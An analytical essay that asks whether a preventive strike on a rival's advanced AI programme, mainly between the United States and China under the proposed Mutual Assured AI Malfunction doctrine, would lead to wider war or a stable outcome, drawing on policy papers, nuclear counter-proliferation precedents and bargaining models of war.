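# Would a successful preventive strike on an AI programme lead to wider war or to a stable outcome?

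## What is meant by a strike, by success and by escalation

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. The standard example is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Some strategists now argue that a programme to build very advanced artificial intelligence could provoke such an attack from a rival that feared what the programme would let its owner do.

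Suppose one state attacks and disables its rival's leading AI project, and the rival's government knows, or strongly suspects, who did it. That government could retaliate hard enough to start a war, or make one limited reply and stop. It could also rebuild somewhere safer without retaliating, and face a second attack a few years later. Analysts have written mostly about the decision to strike and how to deter it, but nobody can judge that decision well without some idea of which outcome is likely.

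### Why a state might strike

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all of them. If AI took over the work of AI research, each generation could help to build the next one faster, and a small lead could grow into a very large one. A government might strike because it fears that such a lead could give a rival a "decisive strategic advantage", which Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to stay in that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI can deliver this, but they think a government that feared it might accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

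Talk of an AI race has fed the fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and President Donald Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote both in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and point out that states have gone to war before when they had this fear.

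The belief may well be wrong. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A state without AGI could still resist conquest and blackmail if it could destroy some of its attacker's cities. But Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence at the research institute RAND, argues in the same collection that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect of it. Those expectations would also shape the aftermath of a strike, because a government that thought it was months away from lasting dominance would believe it had lost that prospect as well as buildings and chips.

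A promise of good behaviour from the leading state might do little to calm its rival, because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Patell and Guest describe how AI could make it worse. Penalties that hold a government to its word today could look trivial to it once it was far richer and stronger. By then it might also have new leaders, or the same leaders with larger ambitions. They think the rival would be easier to reassure if it were unsure that dominance was possible.

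A strike needs a target, and at present the most advanced AI depends on a few very large data centres. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, notes in the Perry World House collection that a handful of companies supply the specialised chips, and that outsiders can observe the construction and power use of the largest sites. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes computing power as "very centralized" and fairly easy to sabotage. Mueller is less sure, and thinks that crippling the American AI industry by physical attack would take "more than a few low-casualty pinpricks", given its size and variety.

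The disagreement over how large an attack is needed to stop a programme matters for escalation. The target could leave one small attack unanswered, but a broad campaign would look more like the start of a war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, introduced the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for deterrence based on such strikes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence through mutual assured destruction, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the bid. According to the paper, rivals have reason to feel threatened because the state that builds a superintelligence might lose control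 of it, or might keep control and use it against everyone else.

The means they list range from covert operations that degrade a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) to physical damage that disables the infrastructure. Delaney extends the range and orders it by severity: cyberattack, deniable sabotage, the killing of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear weapons. He expects likelihood to fall steeply as severity increases.

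Delaney also breaks the case for MAIM into separate claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the attacker for simplicity. The claims are that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, that China would therefore attack American AI development, and that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. If this last prediction, about the aftermath of a strike, is false, China may not dare to strike, and if it strikes anyway, the result could be the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

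By 2026 the idea had entered policy debate, although analysts dispute whether it could work. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urges American policymakers to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would permit limited military action against a superintelligence project as a last resort. The draft calls for the use of force to stop once the threat has clearly gone, but whether the fighting ends then also depends on how the attacked state responds.

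### Preventive and pre-emptive strikes

Preventive and pre-emptive strikes differ in motive. A state makes a pre-emptive strike because it believes the other side is about to attack. RAND's *Striking First* (Mueller et al., 2006) uses Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967 as the model case. A preventive strike responds to a more distant danger. The attacker wants to "fight sooner rather than later", usually because it expects the military balance to shift against it. RAND's examples are the Osirak raid and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

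According to RAND, international law usually accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence, but usually not a preventive one. A state that launches a preventive strike on an AI programme therefore starts with a weak legal case, and its target can more easily present retaliation as self-defence and find support for it.

Writers on AI often use "preventive" and "pre-emptive" loosely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that states would threaten to "preemptively sabotage" AI projects that looked like imminent threats to their survival. On RAND's definitions, most such sabotage would be preventive, because it would respond to an imminent capability rather than an imminent attack. But RAND treats the two motives as ends of a continuum, and a government that expected a superintelligence within weeks, and an attack soon after, would be some way towards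 the pre-emptive end.

For AI, Mueller deliberately defines preventive attack broadly, to include cyberattack, sabotage and assassination as well as missiles. He treats attacks on AI facilities during a war about something else separately. If China and the United States fought over Taiwan, either might hit the other's data centres to weaken its economy or its forces. The damage might look the same as that from a preventive attack, but the reasons for stopping or continuing would be different, because the war would not be about the future of the AI programme.

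Most of the precedents are counter-proliferation strikes, meaning preventive strikes on a programme to build a dangerous weapon or technology. So far, most of these programmes have been nuclear.

### Success and escalation

A strike is an operational success if it destroys or disables what the attacker aimed at. It is a strategic success only if it also ends the programme, or delays it long enough to matter, with consequences the attacker accepts. The setback is the length of the delay, and reconstitution is the rebuilding of the programme, openly or in secret.

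How long a delay must be to count as success depends on the technology. Delaney counts a campaign against American AI development as effective if it causes a delay of at least six months. A delay that short would be a poor result for an attack on a nuclear programme, but it could matter a good deal in AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast that AI may bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, six months would equal five years of ordinary progress.

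HCSS, a Dutch institute for strategic studies, describes escalation as an increase in the intensity of a conflict when one state's behaviour crosses a threshold in the eyes of at least one other state. The attacker therefore does not decide alone whether it has escalated. Vertical escalation means more violence or a more severe kind of weapon, as when a state answers a cyberattack with missiles. Horizontal escalation means a spread to new places, targets or parties, as when a state answers a raid on a data centre by attacking a base in a third country. Some thresholds, known as firebreaks, are widely recognised lines at which states tend to stop. The line between cyber and physical attack may be one. Delaney observes that cyberattacks are already a normal part of international rivalry, while physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside its present rules.

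A strike that hit its target could still lead to war, partly because of what it takes to deter the next one. Mueller suggests that a state losing the AI race might happily accept damage to its own AI sector in exchange for damage to the leader's, as a chess player gives up a rook to take a queen. A reply in kind would then punish the attacker very little. To make its retaliation hurt, the leading state would have to hit something the attacker values more, which would mean escalating from the first reply.

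The target may also misread the attack, because AI infrastructure serves the wider economy and the armed forces. Delaney warns that an attack meant only to slow a research project could look like something bigger. Secrecy helps until it fails, but Mueller advises against clandestine attacks on a serious adversary unless the attacker is ready for exposure, because something short of war can grow into a small war, and a small war into a large one.

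Even a quiet target may be rebuilding. Brundage points out that AI depends on algorithmic insights as well as chips, and those insights remain after a building is destroyed. Delaney suggests that the target might continue in hardened underground sites or spread its training runs across many locations. The attacker would then have the same fear as before and a harder target to hit. It could give up or strike again with more force.

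A strike would not automatically lead to wider war. Mueller holds that leaders tend to avoid large risks they can see, and that states do not stumble into wars by accident. A government can choose whether to retaliate, and one facing a nuclear-armed attacker has strong reasons to keep any retaliation small. Delaney expects an attacker to begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time for a settlement before anyone fired a missile. These expectations are reasonable for cautious governments, but a government may not be cautious if it believes its survival is at stake.

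### Four questions for every case

A stable outcome, in what follows, is one in which the exchange ends after at most one limited reply, and neither a new strike nor a war over the programme follows for years. Four questions separate the cases that meet this standard from those that do not:

1. Did the target reply with force within weeks?
2. Did the exchange grow, vertically or horizontally?
3. Did the target rebuild the programme, openly or in secret?
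4. Did another strike, or a war over the programme, follow within ten years?

An outcome can still be stable if the target retaliates, provided that the retaliation is limited and the attacker does not respond to it. It can also be stable if the target rebuilds its programme and the attacker comes to accept this. The fourth question is needed because a case can seem settled too early, as when a target does not retaliate because it lacks the means, but rebuilds in secret and is at war over the programme eight years later. This question is also the hardest to answer, because wars have several causes and historians can disagree about how much a weapons programme contributed.

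Ten years is a sensible period for reactors and enrichment plants. An AI programme might recover, or reach its goal, in far less time. If so, the pressure to strike again would come much sooner than in the nuclear cases, and a quiet first year would be weaker evidence of stability.

No state has made a preventive strike on a rival's bid for AI dominance, so the evidence is all indirect. It comes from analysts' arguments about AI, models of war, strikes on nuclear programmes, fighting between nuclear-armed states, cyber and covert sabotage, experiments, and the attacks on data centres in 2026. The strikes on nuclear programmes are the closest match in purpose, but the states attacked had no nuclear weapons, whereas the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both do.

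## What analysts argue about a strike on an AI programme

Nearly everything analysts have written about a strike on an AI programme concerns the United States and China, and most of it debates Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). MAIM's defenders expect sabotage to lead to bargaining, because neither government would want a major war. Critics expect the target to retaliate, or to continue its programme and provoke heavier attacks. Neither side can cite a real case, so their arguments depend on how a government would interpret an attack and what it would gain by giving in.

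### The case that a strike would stay limited

An attacker can start small. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rival AI projects, and that cyber commands prepare to disrupt a rival's technology even when little is at stake. They recommend that a state tell its rivals its escalation ladder, an ordered series of steps from minor sabotage to severe attack. A state that objected to a rival's project would begin with the milder steps and escalate if the rival continued. Each step would show how strongly the state objected and that it was willing to go further. Where talks had failed to establish what each side would tolerate, they argue, an early attack would show where the limit was.

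Low-level sabotage might become a lasting condition. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) how two tabletop exercises about superintelligence tend to play out. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotage each other's AI projects in secret, and both programmes continue at a slower pace. Abecassis calls this dynamic stable but admits that the sample is small. Players also do not have to live with the consequences of their choices. The games are weak evidence that sabotage does not automatically lead to war. They are also evidence against sabotage or strikes achieving their strategic aim, because Abecassis had yet to see a game in which hacking, or even missile strikes, halted AI development.

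Delaney gives reasons why the United States might settle after a Chinese attack. The American public does not rank AI dominance highly, and would care far more about avoiding a nuclear war if one seemed possible. A settlement that left both countries as major powers would still meet most American aims. And a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI development in exchange for American ones. Delaney adds that China would probably trigger escalation if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the attacker keeps building its own AI after the strike, since if it does, it offers the target no reason to settle.

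Placing AI infrastructure far from population centres could keep the death toll of a strike low. *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, an online summary of the original MAIM paper, lists this among the measures that would keep deterrence stable. Delaney expects a strike that kills fewer people to carry less risk of escalation. He also suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want perfect cybersecurity, because a state that can disrupt a project by hacking has less reason to use missiles.

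Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to change. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930, yet governments later built their security on it. They expect officials to become more willing to accept sabotage as self-defence as they come to understand superintelligence, and think officials may come to see a bid for sole control of it as an act of war. But a new norm would limit escalation only if the attacked state accepted it too, and that state would have the least reason to.

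### How well the defenders answer their critics

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development, unlike a nuclear attack, contains no single event that everyone can see. A country could advance by small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at the point when thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as a rival could react, and that the process might then move too fast for anyone to detect and stop.

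Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, and that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

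This is a good answer about deterrence, but a weaker one about what happens when deterrence fails. Unlike a state that knowingly crosses a line, a state attacked at a point that nobody had declared must guess why its rival attacked and what would make the attacks stop. It may decide that its rival would have attacked whatever it did. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on continuing talks to reduce the guesswork. The two governments have made a start. CNAS notes that their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

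Poor intelligence could also cause a strike on the wrong project. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead in AI, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. An attack based on that evidence could bring retaliation and escalation. Arnold argues that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to AI progress in any case, because better algorithms can matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

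Arnold also describes a spiral in which each government expects its rival to attack as soon as the rival believes it is losing, and so decides to attack first. The motive would then shift from preventive to pre-emptive, and a quick end to the exchange would be harder to imagine because both sides would expect another attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. They answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce it through inspections and other forms of transparency. This is a reasonable defence of their policy, but it concedes that poor visibility makes a strike more likely to lead to conflict, because a government that attacked the wrong site would face the same angry rival with or without a MAIM doctrine.

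The proposed remedy is circular. Under MAIM, a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but Abecassis observes that it needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state might avoid this problem by threatening other targets, including ones unrelated to AI, but that would make horizontal escalation part of the plan from the start.

Analysts also disagree about whether MAIM needs attribution, the ability to establish who carried out an attack. Wildeford and Delaney list it among the things that make nuclear deterrence work and that MAIM lacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need it, because sabotage disrupts a project whoever is responsible. This is true of the damage, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a state can use early attacks to communicate a limit. The target of an anonymous attack does not learn who objects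 or what would satisfy them, so it has nobody to settle with, but an attacker that reveals itself invites retaliation.

Because AI infrastructure also serves the economy and the armed forces, even the lower steps of the escalation ladder might carry some nuclear risk. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

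*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) also considers how large a strike would have to be. In a later essay, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, restates its argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a smaller set of targets. They argue that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. If they are right, a strike could be fairly contained, but a limited strike would not be possible if the attacker had to disable the whole industry.

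Remote sites would save lives but only partly solve the problem of entanglement, because a data centre in a desert could still run services that banks or military planners depend on. Wildeford and Delaney mention that both countries could also agree to build sites used only for AI research. An attacker could then destroy a research project without appearing to attack the economy. However, companies would have to accept less flexible and more exposed facilities, and the struck state would still lose something of enormous value.

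Perhaps the most damaging objection is that the target has little reason to give in. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses essentially as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival sabotage it. The target might as well continue and hope to finish before the next attack.

Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of sabotage. Developers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. If sabotage merely delays a project that promises world dominance, the attacker will have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets outside the AI industry. That would be a shift from deterrence by denial (making a project unlikely to succeed) to deterrence by punishment (making the rival suffer for trying). Abecassis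 considers punishment far more likely to escalate out of control.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its sites, which would leave less for research. Refusing to negotiate would also confirm that its intentions were hostile, and other states could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". They doubt any government would keep refusing for that long if it expected such a response.

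The reply shows how sabotage might slow a programme but not how the exchange would end, and the "next steps" can only mean more force. But the objection has a weakness too, because a halt under attack is worse for the target than a halt under an agreement. Under an agreement the rival would also stop, which would preserve the balance between them, whereas after an attack the rival could carry on alone. The target therefore has a reason to yield if the attacker offers to limit itself, which is the condition Delaney attaches to his own hopes for a settlement.

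### What Delaney's 25% measures

Delaney estimates the probability of each of the three claims in his version of the MAIM argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose its power because of an American superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then attack and cause a delay of at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. These are personal judgements, and multiplying them gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252).

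He describes the result as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. It does not directly measure the risk of war, but the same three numbers also give the chances of four possible outcomes, two of which are relevant to that risk.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects this, but no attack causes a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
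| Attacks cause the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

Delaney includes the six-month delay in his second premise, so his numbers imply a 42% chance that attacks cause the delay. The 25% figure is the chance that attacks cause the delay and the United States also gives way.

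Any war would most likely fall within the remaining 17%, which also includes milder outcomes in which the United States keeps building in protected sites or retaliates once and stops. War could also follow from outcomes elsewhere in the table, since a failed attack might provoke a violent response. If Delaney's numbers are taken at face value, the United States would acquiesce to a damaging Chinese campaign three times in five.

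Delaney treats the premises as "largely independent", but he can multiply his numbers without assuming this, because he states each one as the chance of an event given that the earlier ones have happened. It is less clear that the numbers account for the links between the premises. The one link he acknowledges is that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Attacks would then happen mostly when Beijing had good reason to think that Washington would yield.

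An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the United States is inclined to yield 60% of the time, and a damaging Chinese attack is twice as likely in those cases as in the others. If the overall chance of such an attack stays at 60%, the chance that the United States yields after an attack rises to 75%. Delaney's 25% then rises to 31.5%, and the 17% falls to 10.5%.

Delaney's figures do not account for a link in the opposite direction. If both governments came to believe that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, China would be readier to attack and the United States less willing to give it up. The chance of acquiescence could then fall well below 60%. It is hard to know which effect would be stronger, so the 25% is better read as an illustration of the argument than as a forecast.

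### Whether the leader or the laggard would strike

MAIM assumes that the state falling behind attacks the leader, but the leader may be the more likely attacker. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which pressure to act preventively might lead to war. They judged war unlikely, but thought a state somewhat more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

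RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, describes the method as a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive military action. The researchers applied this framework to AGI and then to the three scenarios. The conclusion is almost the same as in the May 2025 version, except that it now describes preventive *attacks*, rather than preventive *war*, as more likely as an attempt to keep a monopoly. The low absolute probability still refers to war.

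The distinction matters because an attack may not lead to war, and the new wording allows for that. But neither version establishes how dangerous a strike would be once launched. War over AGI could be improbable because strikes usually don't escalate, or because governments would rarely dare to launch one.

A strike by the leader would also leave a different situation, because the attacker would already have AGI and perhaps better defences. The target would have lost its best chance of catching up, and the attack would seem to confirm its worst fears about how the leader meant to use its power. The target might hold back for a time if it had little ability to retaliate, but the leader, having already won, would have little interest in Delaney's mutual slowdown.

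### Whether AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence

How desperate either state became would depend on what it thought AGI could do to its nuclear weapons. Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI for practical reasons. A state trying to disarm a nuclear rival would have to get an enormous number of things right at once, in an operation it could never test under real conditions.

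The rival would have many ways to respond. It could cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, or choose between military plans at random so that no intelligence could predict its choice. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Fearon asks why a government could not smuggle weapons when traffickers smuggle huge quantities of drugs.

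Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy by comparison. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads, yet it cannot safely invade North Korea and has not been able to make its government give up its weapons. Fearon infers that a vast economic lead, including one created by AGI, would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed state. He therefore sees no justification for "present-day panic" or for striking first.

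If Fearon is right, a strike on an AI programme would risk nuclear war to avoid a danger much smaller than it looks. His argument also implies that after the strike, the struck state would still have its nuclear weapons, and both governments would still have the same strong reason to stop fighting.

Others are less confident. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that superintelligent systems could locate a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats the claim as serious but unsettled, and notes that nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant. Fearon objects that once people allow AGI any power consistent with physics, there is no limit to the threats they can imagine. He is persuasive about the practical obstacles, but he cannot prove that a future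 system would fail to overcome them.

But if leaders' expectations matter more than the facts, as Mueller holds, a government might attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* supports Fearon in its analysis of conventional warfare and concludes that preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely, but only to the extent that policymakers share its view of what AGI can do. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, summarises RAND's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI."

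Governments may therefore not act as Fearon's argument implies, even if he is right about the technology. Brundage warns in the same collection that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. That fear would be just as dangerous after a strike, because a government that doubted whether its weapons would survive could not risk waiting to see what its enemy did next.

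Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* surveyed official attitudes and found little sign that either side feared falling decisively behind. American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay there. According to most reports, Chinese experts did not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage, and cared as much about putting AI to use as about having the most capable model. CNAS similarly found in August 2026 that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but did not guide China's AI community as it guided Silicon Valley. These attitudes make a strike less likely for now, but a strike could change them quickly by showing how much importance the attacker attached to AGI.

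### Proposals to make a strike pointless

Mueller distinguishes three ways a state can avert an attack on its AI programme. It can protect the programme so that an attack seems likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival, for example by offering transparency or sharing technology. Threats work badly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Unlike protection and reassurance, they also leave a government under pressure to retaliate after an attack, if only to keep its other threats credible.

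Mazarr combines protection and reassurance in a proposal he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would closely monitor the other's progress and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, each would disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure, and build enough spare capacity to keep working after an attack.

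Mazarr thinks MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM would keep both sides ready to strike first. In the earlier critique, he and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mueller has since developed a related plan with David Frelinger, also of RAND. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack is to absorb it before responding. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict, without disrupting American technological progress. Supporters of MAIM, by contrast, want AI projects to remain vulnerable.

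Resilience could make a quiet aftermath more likely. A government that expected its AI programme to survive would have time to find out who had attacked it, and less need to hit back at once. An attacker that expected to achieve little might not try. The danger comes before the protection is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see the hardening of AI sites as a drastic escalation. A frightened rival might attack early, because it would need a larger attack to have the same effect later.

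Mazarr expects no such moment of panic, because superintelligence would arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and no single advance would give one country absolute power. The whole plan depends on this expectation. If AI research accelerated sharply, hidden and hardened sites would look like preparations for a bid for dominance, and a promise not to attack would be hard to believe. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

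### The CNAS study and the reaction to it

In most of this literature, China is the attacker. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considered the opposite case in the CNAS study of August 2026, in which China comes close to AGI first. Besides the exercise on intervention, he recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI and create diplomatic channels with Beijing to discuss AGI. Stokes also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would first have to turn it into wealth, military strength and influence. That would take time, which weakens the case for striking at the last minute.

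Stokes is much more worried about bombing than about sabotage. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) reports Stokes's view that a state that had fallen behind could try sabotage by infiltration or hacking, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, reports that the study describes military strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war.

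The study thus lists strikes as an option without predicting that they would stay limited. Theft, which it also proposes, might be safer than either form of attack. Beijing would lose its lead, but its programme would remain intact, so it would have less cause to retaliate.

Chinese media treated the study as a proposal for war. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on the news site Guancha (观察者网), reports the charge that the idea is extremely reckless. It objects that an imagined technology has become a reason to attack civilian infrastructure, which pushes technological competition towards open war.

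*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a version on the Chinese-language Canadian site 华侨网, adds that a think tank's report is not American government policy, but that discussing such strikes in public poisons the atmosphere. It also quotes the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned that any strike on Chinese data centres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. The commentary reports that Stokes told an online event in early September that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such a strike.

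For *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), the Shanghai outlet Kankan News (看看新闻) consulted Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in the city. The headline attributes talk of attacking Chinese data centres to American anxiety.

These are press commentaries, not Chinese government statements, and they cannot show what Beijing would do after a real attack. They are relevant to the claim that norms will change to permit one, because in September 2026 Chinese commentators were describing data centres as civilian infrastructure, and one wrote that technological competition is no reason to declare war. If the Chinese government wanted to respond mildly to a strike, it would have to justify that response to a public that had heard these arguments.

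## What models of war predict after a strike

A government that has to answer to an angry public can still choose how far to escalate. Formal models of war reduce that choice to a few quantities, such as each side's chance of winning and its losses from fighting, and predict what a rational government would do. These models help to identify what would give either side a reason to keep fighting after a strike on an AI programme, but they cannot give the probability of war.

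### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

The standard model treats war as a failure of bargaining. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states dividing $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range.

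Suppose one state would win a war with probability p, and the war would inflict losses of c₁ on that state and c₂ on the other, measured as shares of what they are disputing. Both then prefer peace whenever the first state's share lies between p − c₁ and p + c₂. A more destructive war widens this range.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might still fight. First, they may have private information about their strength or resolve, and a reason to exaggerate how strong or resolved they are. If both states in the example were sure of winning, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. Second, they may face a commitment problem, where they can't trust each other to keep a deal that both would prefer to war.

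These explanations imply different aftermaths. A strike shows what the attacker can reach and what it will risk, and the response shows how much the target will bear. If the two governments had misjudged each other, this information could bring a settlement closer, but it would do little to solve a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the example of Britain, which went to war in 1939 as it became more certain about Hitler's aims and concluded that it could not accept what would satisfy him.

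### What a strike does to the coming shift in power

Suppose two states are equally strong today, but one will be much stronger next year, when its AI project succeeds. Its rival could attack now, while the odds are even. To prevent this, the rising state must offer the rival at least as much, over many years, as the rival expects to gain from war. It can give up everything this year, but both governments know that from next year it will be strong enough to demand more, and will do so. If the most it can credibly promise is worth less to the rival than war, the rival attacks.

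In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, so the rival could have reason to attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

Powell shows that fighting breaks out when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. For states that care enough about the future, this condition becomes

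Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning a war and d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20%, the rival attacks when Δ is more than 25 percentage points (0.2 ÷ 0.8). A rise from 50% to 90% would cause a war, while a rise from 50% to 65% would leave room for a deal.

Suppose, with the same invented figures, that a strike ends the programme for good. The target's chance of winning stays at 50% and Δ is zero. The attacker has what it wanted and no further reason to fight over the programme, though the target may want revenge.

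If the target can rebuild in three years, the strike only delays the 40-point shift, and the attacker will face the same choice again. With perfect knowledge, it would wait until just before the shift, but a real government would not know when the shift was coming and might attack early to be safe.

A strike could also leave the target able to rebuild only a lesser programme, one that would raise its chance of winning a war to 65%. The attacker would dislike this outcome but would not go to war to prevent it. A strike can therefore succeed strategically without ending a programme for ever, provided it reduces the eventual shift in power to below the level that makes war worthwhile.

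The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because a large change spread over many years may never exceed the threshold in any single year. In the Perry World House collection, Fearon gives a reason to expect a slow change. An AI system might have brilliant ideas for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small production decisions and teach an army to use the result. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's 1995 argument to superintelligence, instead finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it, mainly because of the commitment problem. The two share the model's logic and differ largely on how much power AI would bring and how quickly.

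Powell's condition cannot be met if war would destroy half or more of what is at stake. The rising state's chance of winning would have to increase by at least 100 percentage points, which is impossible if it already has some chance of winning. This is reassuring because a nuclear war would probably be that destructive. An attacker could still persuade itself to strike by assuming that the target would not respond with war, and counting only the modest losses from the strike itself. The model cannot be used to test that assumption, because it treats war as a single decision that ends with a winner.

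Fearon writes that a rising state can have an incentive to limit or share the sources of its new strength to avoid attack. Under the old European practice of "compensation", for example, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains. This option would still be available after a strike, when the struck state might accept limits on its new data centres or offer its rival access to its AI systems.

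The strike might make a bargain easier to keep. In Fearon's model, the declining state would not need to fight now if it could convince its rival that it would fight later rather than give in to new demands. A government that has already struck once is more believable when it threatens to strike again.

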